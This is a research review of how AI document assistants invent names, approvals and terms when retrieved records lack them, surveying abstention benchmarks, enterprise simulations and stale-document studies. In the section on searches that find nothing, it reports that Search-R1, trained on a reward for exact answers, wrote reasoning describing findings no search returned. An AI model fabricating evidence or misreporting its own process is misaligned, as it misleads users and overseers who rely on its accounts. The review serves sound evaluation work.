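To check the cause, Rayeed and colleagues edited pages that did name the disease. When they replaced its name with that of its disease family, the models abstained 17.4 points less often than when they deleted the sentence naming it. The models still guessed when explicitly told to abstain if the page named only a broad category.

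Office messages often contain only part of an answer. A colleague might write "finance are happy with this", which names a department but no person. If the search also returns an organisation chart, the model can pick a name from the people listed in finance. This resembles the multiple-choice test, though nobody has shown that the effect is the same size.

Passages that contain a wrong answer are even harder for models to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compared passages that lacked the answer with passages where a plausible but incorrect answer replaced the right one. According to Rayeed and colleagues' summary, small models instructed to abstain handled the missing answers but not the replaced ones.

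### Newer models and searches that find nothing

The most recent evidence on large models comes from Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They used 557 public questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles that supplied the answer and any other passage containing it. The models could then search up to eight times. In each cell below, the first figure is for Natural Questions and the second is for HotpotQA.

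| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% / 12.3% | 79.0% / 84.3% | 4.3% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% / 41.3% | 69.6% / 55.0% | 5.8% / 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% / 40.7% | 50.6% / 48.7% | 14.8% / 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 2.3% | 35.0% / 47.7% | 35.0% / 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 2.0% | 52.9% / 49.7% | 41.6% / 41.3% |
| Search-R1 | 0% / 0% | 94.2% / 97.0% | 5.1% / 3.0% |

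The remaining runs ended without an answer. The wrong-answer rates are upper limits because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers. Across the models, 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage returned by the search.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the table, almost never abstained. But in these runs the researchers had not told them to rely only on the documents, and they often had the right answer from training. When the researchers told them to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence, the models' average abstention rate rose from 1.4% to only 17.3%. Neither figure predicts how often the models would invent an approver, because they would have no answer from training. They might abstain more often, or they might guess.

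Chandradevan and colleagues blame part of the problem on the search tool, which returns its five best passages however poor they are, so the model gets no signal that the search has failed. When the tool returned an empty list instead, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from 15.2% to 85.6% on Natural Questions, and Haiku 4.5's rose from 15.6% to 25.3%. The irrelevant passages therefore caused most of Qwen3-8B's guessing. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed even when the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable.

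Search-R1's results fit the argument about incentives. Its developers trained it to search by rewarding only answers that exactly matched the correct one, so it never got a reward for answering "unknown". Even when the tool reported a failed search, it abstained in fewer than 1% of runs. In 72% of the runs where it then answered incorrectly, its written reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. The test didn't include the same model without that training, so the reward may not be the only cause.

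### Questions that assume an answer exists

The question "Who approved the discount?" implies that somebody did. If nobody approved it, any name the model gives is wrong, and a helpful reply has to correct the premise. Joren and colleagues left misleading questions like this out of one of their test sets, so their results don't show how models handle them.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on false assumptions using 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". None of them appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The researchers gave the models no documents and counted any reply that did not abstain as an invention. Six open models invented an answer 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term or name existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. On a sample of terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial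 model, did so 6.3% and 41.6% of the time, respectively.

The assumption that a term exists doesn't fully explain why models invent answers. Asking when a term originated also assumes that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer to only 0.9% of date questions about terms, compared with 14.3% of questions about whether they existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent more when a question allows a wide range of answers, as questions about meaning do, but they didn't test "who" questions. Asking who approved something allows only a few answers, which might discourage invention, but in an office the plausible candidates are easy to list.

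An abstention can also repeat the false assumption. Jung and Gonen found replies that declined to give a date or place but still treated the invented thing as real. Similarly, "I couldn't find who approved the discount" suggests that somebody approved it. They also read 64 abstentions and found false or non-existent details about related subjects in 17.2% of them. A document assistant might correctly report that it found no approval, then add that the vice-president normally approves discounts below 15%, even though no company policy says so.

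Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect whether the model answers. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how a claim was presented to the model before it answered. When the claim appeared as a confident statement in the assistant's own earlier turn, Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often on neutral evidence. Once the assistant has named the vice-president, it may therefore be less likely to abstain when the salesperson asks again, and the false approval could persist.

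When the user insisted on the claim, however, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5, and barely changed for Gemma. The user asked the model to confirm the claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention, so the request for confirmation may explain the rise better than the pressure does. An employee who asks "Is there a record that anyone approved this?" may get a more reliable answer than one who asks who approved it, but no one has tested those two wordings on company records.

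### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for the cause of a guess in a model's internal calculations. A model represents text as lists of numbers, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties. Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a public name, such as a film's or an athlete's. By changing the strength of these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

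*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction for abstention. Adding it to Llama 3.1's calculations made the model abstain on 98% of answerable questions, compared with 3% for a random direction. In all five models tested, subtracting it reduced the share of replies that abstained without attempting an answer to between 4% and 16%, compared with 35% to 70% for a random direction. In Qwen 3.5, adding the direction mostly produced replies that abstained but still attempted an answer. In a search over company documents, such a reply might be "I found no record, but it was probably the sales vice-president."

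These results suggest how the model might invent an approval. A well-known customer or a familiar job title could set off the signal for a recognised name, which could stop the model from abstaining even though it has no information about the approval. This is a conjecture, because the work on recognition used public names, while an employee's name may be new to the model or may match a famous person's.

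Jung and Gonen found that, across models and types of question, abstention on invented names correlated much more closely with abstention on rare real names (0.78) than with abstention on common names (0.31). Most employees' names are rare in training text, so this is indirect evidence that a model may treat a real colleague's name much like an invented one. But in a document assistant, the name also appears in the retrieved passages, which could make it seem familiar.

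### Training can reduce the guessing

None of these causes makes invention inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species and allowed "NA" as a reply. The best, gpt-5-nano, invented an answer in 0.5% of cases, and the worst, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, in 92%.

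A larger model is not necessarily less likely to invent an answer. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama invented meanings for 50.9% of the made-up terms, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Some models with low rates also declined to answer more often when asked about real things, so a low rate can partly reflect a general tendency not to answer.

In a test reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and asked its models the questions anyway. The earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI says that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident during training because confident answers can earn a high reward, and that GPT-5 recognises impossible tasks more accurately.

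The comparison is good evidence that developers can reduce this behaviour, although the two models differ in many ways and the announcement doesn't show which change in training was responsible. It is also an easier test than the discount question, because GPT-5 had no image at all, whereas the document assistant has relevant passages to work from. A closer equivalent would keep the chart and delete only the label the question asks about.

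## How related documents lead to wrong names, approvals and terms

In the discount example, the assistant made up the approval but took the sales vice-president's name from the organisation chart and the discount from the request. The date could have come from the draft contract. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, uses the term "wrong linking" for a summary that joins real items from the conversation incorrectly.

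Two of Leung and colleagues' examples show how this differs from outright invention. When they asked for a patient's medical history, their system included Parkinson's disease, which appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. When they asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium, it answered the New York Stock Exchange. The documents didn't name an exchange, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

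An assistant can also give a false answer by faithfully repeating a record that is wrong or leaves out a later promise. A reader can detect an invention or a wrong link by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages, but needs a more accurate or complete record to detect a mistake in the record itself.

### Roles read as acts

Suppose a policy makes the head of purchasing responsible for approving new suppliers. An assistant that retrieves the policy and a new supplier's contract may answer that the head of purchasing approved the supplier. That answer could be wrong, because the policy only covers who may approve suppliers. A deputy may have signed while the head was on leave, or the buyer may have skipped the approval.

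In some of Lee and colleagues' questions about simulated projects, the wrong person's name appears in a message about the right subject. One question asks who posted two versions of a report. Beth Ellis posted both, but a kickoff message makes Arun Tatum responsible for the report. Another asks who set a deadline. Leila Sloane, who works for the client, set it, but Sophie Laurent forwards it to a colleague. Models tested on HERB, another simulated company, made a related mistake by crediting current team members with earlier work.

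### Discussion read as a decision

In a meeting, someone might suggest launching in May, and the conversation might move on without an objection. An assistant may later report that the company decided to launch in May.

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) looked for errors like this in 20 transcripts of product-design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. GPT-5.2 wrote questions that a participant might ask an AI assistant, and used the results of earlier questions to find the kinds that assistants answered badly. In a separate step, it scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. An answer with 3 or less on either scale counted as a failure. The assistants received the transcript with each question, so a failed document search can't explain their mistakes.

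GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures, because the method looked for weak points. On five of the transcripts, the method found failures in 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when it chose question types at random.

The Microsoft researchers sorted the 1,049 failures into eight categories, four of which directly concern names, approvals and decisions. The table shows each category's share of the failures, not of all answers.

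| Type of failure | All three models | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording turned into a confident claim | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| Statement credited to the wrong speaker | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Tentative discussion reported as a decision | 13.4% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| Invented or overly specific task | 10.4% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% |

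The largest category includes answers that give a definite meaning to a word like "this" when the transcript leaves it unclear. The assistant can make the same mistake when someone in the transcript replies "fine by me". In the last category, the assistant takes a general discussion and adds an owner, a commitment or a due date that nobody stated.

GPT-5.2-chat and GPT-4.1 both invent tasks in about 0.8% of answers, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates come from multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures that are invented tasks. That share is largest for GPT-5.2-chat because it made fewer mistakes of most other kinds.

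The scoring model makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers, 85% of those it flagged were real failures, and it found 81% of all the failures. The three assistants are no longer OpenAI's newest models, but some of the questions seem to be hard for models in general. Khairy and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B on the 1,047 questions left after removing duplicates, and all five models failed on 124 of them.

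### Wrong speakers and shared names

Those tests started from transcripts that already had speaker labels. Meeting software has to produce the labels by separating the voices in a recording and matching each voice to a person. If it gets a name wrong, the mistake is in the company's records before anyone asks the document assistant a question.

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) measured this with synthetic recordings of meetings at simulated organisations. They work at Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker. They gave two systems, one built on OpenAI's models and one on Google's Gemini models, 238 meetings with different amounts of background information. One measure was how often the systems assigned a task from the meeting to the right person.

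| Information available | OpenAI system | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting only | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also the system's own notes from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also emails, slides, a list of names and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The two columns aren't comparable because the OpenAI system got credit for part of a name, while the Gemini system needed an exact match. Within each column, the system's own earlier notes barely helped, but the company's names and voice samples helped a lot. For one of Devon Ashby's tasks, the OpenAI system wrote "Bevan" from the audio alone and "Devin" with its earlier notes. It wrote the correct name only with the full background information.

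The share of words the OpenAI system got wrong fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%, so a transcript can look almost as accurate overall while assigning many more tasks to the wrong people. Real speech may produce different error rates. Even with the full background information, both systems failed to name the right person for roughly a third of the tasks. If a company stores these notes, a document assistant can quote them accurately and still name the wrong person.

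Group chats usually record who wrote each message, but later processing can discard that information. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tested memory systems, which condense conversations into short facts that a model can look up later. These systems were designed for one user's history, and they extract and retrieve facts without using the speaker's identity. For example, if a system shortens a buyer's message "I'm happy with that price" to "the price is acceptable", the stored fact no longer shows who agreed or whether that person had the authority to agree.

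A correct name can still match more than one person. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies instructions such as "email Alex about the launch" in a company with more than one Alex. It treats a reference as ambiguous if more than one candidate is still plausible after the agent has considered all its information, in which case the agent should ask which one the user means. Across 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other records, agents always chose the right tool, but those that didn't check the target first used it on the wrong person, document or other item in 24% to 26% of runs.

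The researchers chose the tasks to cause confusion and measured actions rather than answers, so those figures don't predict how often a document assistant will confuse two people in an answer. But the same confusion could attach one Alex's job title to the other Alex's approval. Leung and colleagues' system mixed up two people with different names. They asked it what sentences two defendants had received in separate court cases. It correctly said that M. Ward had received four years, but then added that Q. Ruiz could appeal "this judgment" within 30 days, although Ruiz had received five years in the other case.

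### Drafts and old versions

A false contract term often comes from a genuine document. Suppose a supplier's draft allows 60 days for payment, but the parties sign a contract that allows 30. If the search returns only the draft, an assistant may report 60 days as the agreed term. The same error can occur with a signed contract if a later amendment changed the payment period.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how strongly outdated documents affect answers about public facts. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies where official sources had changed the correct answer. They first asked models the questions without any documents, then added one that supported the old answer. Adding the outdated document overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's, although the prompt didn't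 tell either model to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. With the newer GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that had been correct without it.

These models failed to give the right answer even though they had learned it in training. A model that was not trained on the company's payment terms has nothing to compare the draft with, so it may be even more likely to accept the old version.

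Dates on the documents help less than one might expect. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues used the same old document and varied only the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

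For a company, this suggests that the note "Draft, 3 March" is a weaker signal than "Replaced by the contract signed on 20 March". Few drafts contain the second kind of note, because someone would have to go back and add it after the contract was signed.

Amendments can cause errors even when the search finds all of them, because the model must work out what the combined text now requires. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Prior and colleagues in which language models merged amendments into laws, the same kind of work that a contract with several amendments requires. The result exactly matched the correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments, though even a small difference in wording counted as a failure.

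### Conflicting records in a simulated company

MMEnterprise-Bench, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, combines many of these problems in one archive. They started with 12 research papers and 18 government publications and had language models turn each into a project at an invented company. During a project, staff share results, notice errors, send corrections and revise documents. The old versions stay in the archive, as they would in most companies. The archive holds 7,140 records, including 4,231 chat messages and 1,415 images, slides or pages of PDF files.

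Of the 1,613 questions, 1,102 have consistent evidence, 424 involve conflicting records and 87 have no answer in the archive. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by changing one name or condition in an answerable question. For each question, an embedding search returned either 10 or 50 records, and the model received them in date order. The researchers instructed the model not to guess and to report when the records didn't establish an answer.

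The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models. Each cell gives the result with 10 records, then with 50.

| Model | Attribution (80 questions) | Conflict between sources (212) | Changes over time (212) | Unanswerable (87) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3 → 68.8 | 36.3 → 55.2 | 32.5 → 56.1 | 65.5 → 72.4 | 52.6 → 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.5 → 65.0 | 35.4 → 52.8 | 33.5 → 54.2 | 63.2 → 67.8 | 51.3 → 65.8 |
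| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.5 → 71.3 | 28.8 → 46.7 | 30.2 → 54.2 | 87.4 → 74.7 | 47.6 → 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8 → 72.5 | 27.4 → 49.1 | 28.8 → 50.9 | 74.7 → 80.5 | 45.9 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.5 → 56.3 | 22.6 → 35.8 | 20.3 → 38.7 | 75.9 → 71.3 | 38.6 → 50.3 |

Even with 50 records, the best model got more than a quarter of the attribution questions wrong. These errors include abstentions on answerable questions as well as false names. Many probably began with the search, which on average found only 41.3% of the needed records in the top 10 results and 57.0% in the top 50. Images aren't the main cause, since 97.5% of the attribution questions need only text.

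Conflicting records were harder still. In one example, staff revise a memo, correcting a count of interviews from 43 to 34 and adding a new row with the value 23. A separate page still has an older figure of 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34. It used the right memo but gave the interview count instead of 23.

The newest version isn't always the right one either. In another example, staff moved a deadline from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but when asked for the previous one, it gave the new deadline again. In a dispute over whether someone delivered on time, the earlier deadline could be the one that matters.

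Retrieving more records improved the overall score of all ten models in the table, but on unanswerable questions six got worse and four got better. The correct response to these questions is to say that the records don't contain the answer, so a failure generally means the model made an unsupported claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 11 of the 87 unanswerable questions with 10 records and on 22 with 50, while its correct answers to the 80 attribution questions rose from 42 to 57. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on both types of question, with its failures on unanswerable ones falling from 30 to 24.

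This may be because 50 records contain more names and figures close to the subject, so a model has more chances to make a wrong link. A stronger model may be able to use the same material to rule out wrong answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and 87 questions are too few to conclude much from small differences. The grading is also somewhat uncertain because the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the models tested. A company that retrieves more passages to avoid missing answers should still check how this affects questions that have no answer.

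### When the obvious record is wrong

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, wrote questions for which the most obvious record gives the wrong answer. The questions concern a simulated financial-technology company with 250 customers, 3,506 recorded calls, 2,367 documents, and databases of sales and support requests. The researchers, who work at the company Eon, tested six models in each of two agent programs, which let a model search this data for itself. Only one program let the model run code. Each of the 12 resulting agents answered eight questions three times.

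One question is about the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The credit field in the contract record contains 0. But on a call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson responsible for the customer promised 5 percentage points off for every month of the contract in which the customer had opened an urgent support ticket. The discount would start from the first such month and could not exceed 15%. The salesperson said the promise was not yet in the contract paperwork.

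To work out the credit, an agent has to combine the call with the support tickets. The contract ran from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four different months: December, March, May and September. The credit is therefore

min(4 × 5, 15) = 15%

It runs for ten months, from December 2023 through September 2024. The agents gave the percentage, starting month and number of months correctly in 10 of 36 runs.

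An agent that stops searching at the contract record will answer that the company owes nothing, which matches the record. The benchmark scores that answer as wrong because it treats the promise as binding. A real company might dispute whether a salesperson can change a contract on a call, so the most useful answer would report both the 0 in the record and the promise.

Another question concerns a deal that appears in two sales databases with different amounts. A field in one database identifies the other as the system of record, the one the company treats as authoritative. This label mainly helped the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.1, which answered correctly in all six runs. The other five models answered correctly in only one of their 30 combined runs.

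The two hardest questions had no such label. One was which of three renewal offers a customer signed and what price increase it contained. All three offers are genuine and for the right customer, but each gives an expiry date for its price, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. The other question was which engineer has the most open tasks on the company's roadmap, its plan of future engineering work. The company had moved the roadmap to a new project, but the old project was still there and wasn't marked as out of use.

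The agents answered correctly in one of these runs, on the renewal offers. The paper reports 84 runs in its abstract but 72 in its conclusion, and 72 matches 12 agents answering two questions three times each. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without the ability to run code, answered correctly in 18 of its 24 runs, and all six of its failures were on these two questions. GPT-6 Astra got 13 of 24 right with the better of its two programs, and none of the other four models got more than 6 right with either program.

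Picking one of the three renewal offers at random would give the right answer in about 12 of 36 runs. The agents chose correctly only once, which suggests that something about the records led them to a wrong offer. All the runs used the same three offers, so a single misleading detail could account for most of the failures.

The agents also seem to have stopped looking too early. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 7 to 17 searches or other actions on the two hardest questions, fewer than on any of the other six, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent stops searching once it finds a plausible value in the record named in the question. They didn't save the agents' answers, so they can't tell which of the wrong offers the agents chose.

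## How often models invent answers in tests

The company's records contained the signed renewal offer and the promised service credit, so a more thorough search could have answered both questions. To measure how often models invent answers, researchers also need to ask questions that the available documents can't answer and count how often a model answers anyway. The results range from 0 of 20 questions to 53 of 54 trials. Much of this spread comes from differences in the models, the passages they received and what each test counted as a failure, and some comes from the small number of questions.

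### Unanswerable questions in a simulated company

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HERB, a test that Salesforce built around a simulated software company. The company has 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 records, most of them chat messages. The researchers wrote 41 question templates by hand, then simulated the office work that would produce the answers. In one project, an employee drafts a requirements document, a colleague comments on it in chat, and two others suggest changes in a meeting. To answer the matching question, the system must give the employee IDs of the author and all the reviewers, so it has to work out who gave feedback. Some employees share a name, which makes this harder.

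Of the 1,514 questions, 815 have an answer and 699 don't. Choubey and colleagues made the unanswerable ones by applying the same templates to projects that lack the evidence. For example, they asked for links to competitors' product demonstrations in a project where nobody had discussed competitors.

The table shows results for some of the systems. The score for answerable questions is the average of the ratings for written answers and a measure of how accurately the system listed people, customers and files.

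| System | Answerable questions (score out of 100) | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no documents | 4.6 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o, embedding search | 16.8 | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, embedding and keyword search | 20.6 | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o, search through a graph of linked items | 10.3 | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 33.0 | 23.0% |
| o4-mini as an agent | 28.5 | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick as an agent | 29.0 | 57.2% |
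| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 25.4 | 63.7% |

GPT-4o recognised 620 of the 699 unanswerable questions without documents, but only 201 with embedding search. However, without documents it scored zero on questions about people, customers and files. An assistant that always abstained would recognise every unanswerable question, so these counts mean little without the scores for answerable ones.

A model can answer questions better without inventing more answers. When tested as agents, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored almost the same on answerable questions, but Maverick recognised more than nine times as many unanswerable ones.

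Choubey and colleagues also gave models all the records on the relevant product, about 3% of the archive, and compared this with having an agent search the same records. GPT-4o recognised 59.9% of unanswerable questions when it had all the records and 29.3% when it had to search. The largest Llama 3.1 model recognised 52.8% with all the records and 34.8% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did less than four points better with all the records. One possible reason is that a model can check that an answer is missing only when it has all the records.

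These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Lee and colleagues tested newer models on their own simulated company, and those models also had trouble recognising when the records did not contain enough information.

### People who don't exist and clauses a lease lacks

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that generates its documents from a database of invented people, properties and companies. It uses templates to turn the data into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear throughout, so the agent who closes a lease can also have a staff evaluation. Because the database lists every fact, a program can score the answers without a language model as grader.

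About a tenth of the questions test for invention. Some concern people or companies that don't appear in any document, whose names the program took from the unused part of its name list. Others concern a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The pet question is closer to the discount example because the model has the right document, but the answer isn't in it. Roig combines both kinds in one invention rate, so the results don't show which is harder.

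Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a larger version on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. All 35 answered questions about document sets of around 32,000 tokens, but only 26 did so at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, mostly because the others didn't support inputs that long. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The table gives each model's lowest invention rate at any setting.

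| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

With short inputs, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers, at 1.19%, compared with a median of about 26%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models invented answers to more than 10% of the questions. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to nearly 70% as inputs got longer, so a company should test a model at the length it plans to use.

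A basic document assistant is closer to the short-input test, because twenty passages of a few hundred tokens each add up to less than 10,000. An agent that opens whole files over many rounds can accumulate far more.

A model can be good at finding facts and still often invent an answer when the fact is missing. With short inputs, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly. But when there was no answer, Llama invented one 49.5% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air 3.4%. A company that tests an assistant only on questions that have answers would miss this difference.

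Companies will probably see somewhat higher rates in practice, because the table uses each model's best setting. Developers often set the temperature to zero to make answers more factual, but in Roig's tests zero gave the lowest invention rate in only 47% of combinations of model, input length and hardware.

The earlier RIKER study shows how unreliable small tests can be. For short inputs, it had only about 11 questions that tested for invented answers, and each model answered them eight times. GLM 4.5 never invented an answer, while Qwen3 Next invented one 40.9% of the time. In the larger study, their lowest rates were 1.2% and 7.0%. Different temperature settings may explain part of the change, but repeating the same few questions gives little information about how a model would handle others.

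Neither RIKER study had a search step, because the models received all the documents directly. The documents were in English, and the larger study left out closed models such as GPT and Claude. A lease is also easier to check than a chat thread, because a model can look for a standard clause, such as one about pets, while in a thread it may have to decide whether "fine by me" is an approval.

### Three commercial products

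Do Rosario and colleagues tested three complete products, including their search. They took 1,000 questions about public facts, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same documents to every product. They checked the collection and found that 18 documents didn't contain the expected answer. They kept the questions for those documents as canary questions and asked each one three times.

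| Product and model | Canary trials answered | Answers that were true |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google, with Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

If only false answers count, the rates fall to 5.6% for CustomGPT.ai, 11.1% for OpenAI and 37.0% for Google. For private facts, the two ways of counting should give closer results, because the models can't know the answers from training. Although they didn't test this, do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines to answer will invent answers about contracts and internal documents.

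The test can't distinguish between the two lower rates, which correspond to three and four of the 18 questions. Do Rosario and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 28.7% for CustomGPT.ai. That interval treats the 54 trials as independent, although the number of canary questions a product answered changed by at most one between rounds. If each question is counted once, three out of 18 gives an interval of about 6% to 39%. Google's rate is still clearly higher.

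The products also behaved differently when the search found little. Outside the canary questions, CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times, and its search had returned no citations in 258 of those cases. Google's search attached passages to almost every request, and its product abstained on 0.2% of all questions. This fits Chandradevan and colleagues' finding that some models abstain much more often when the search returns nothing than when it returns irrelevant passages.

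The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's products to rely on the documents and explained how to decline to answer. CustomGPT.ai's product didn't get the instructions on declining, because it uses project-level settings instead of a message with each request. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but this difference probably put their product at a disadvantage. The models also ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and Google's was a cheaper "Flash" model, so the ranking doesn't show what each company's best model can do.

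### What a perfect score on 20 questions means

Sun and colleagues included 20 questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench whose answers are missing from the simulated company's documents. GPT-5.4 handled all 20 correctly with keyword search, with embedding search and with an agent using shell tools. That is encouraging, but 20 questions are too few to show that models rarely invent answers.

If a model invents an answer to a share r of such questions, and the questions are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n of them is

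(1 − r)ⁿ

The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a perfect score on 20 questions is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true invention rate of up to about 14%, at a one-sided 95% bound. A model that invents answers to 5% of such questions would get all 20 right about 36% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, a company would need 299 questions with no invented answers.

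The three search methods were tested with the same questions and the same model, so their 60 results aren't independent. Even 60 independent successes would lower the bound only to 4.9%. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers.

The same model ran OpenAI's product in the canary study, where it answered four of the 18 questions. If those four failures had been equally likely to occur on any of the 38 questions in the two tests, all four would have been in the canary study only about 4% of the time. The tests therefore probably differ in difficulty for this model, likely for two reasons. GPT-5.4 could answer some canary questions from its training, but not questions about the invented company in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. It also had reasoning turned off in the canary study and set to medium in EnterpriseRAG-Bench.

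### When the passages are on the right topic

Some of the worst results come from *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test whose passages resemble those in the discount example. It is separate from EnterpriseRAG-Bench. The researchers took 491 questions in Chinese from real company logs and paired them with retrieved documents. In 227 cases, the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Such cases were rare in the logs, so the researchers created 215 of the 227 themselves.

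Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 models, but it correctly declined to answer only 42.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 declined in about 10% of cases and one Qwen3 model in 6.6%. The version of Qwen3 235B that reasons before answering correctly declined 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version.

The table puts these results next to the earlier ones. The rates aren't directly comparable, but it shows how much the tests differ.

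| Test | What the model received | Answered instead of declining |
|---|---|---|
| HERB, GPT-4o with basic search | Search results | 71% to 75% |
| RIKER, 35 models with short inputs | All the documents | 1% to 78%, median 26% |
| Canary study, three products | Search results | 17% to 98% |
| EnterpriseRAG, Claude Opus 4.5 | Passages on the topic without the full answer | 57% |
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 | Search results | 0 of 20 |

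The choice of model makes a large difference, since the RIKER models' results differed widely on the same questions and documents. But the same model's results can also change with its access to documents. GPT-4o recognised 89% of HERB's unanswerable questions when it had no documents and less than a third when it used basic search.

The task also matters. Miao and colleagues combined each question with an average of eight instructions about the model's role, the format of the answer and the use of evidence. A model that has to produce a table in a particular style may be less likely to reply that the information is missing. Only two of the 13 models refused correctly significantly more often when the prompt explicitly covered how to handle evidence. But the researchers didn't assign those instructions at random, so the cases with and without them may differ in other ways.

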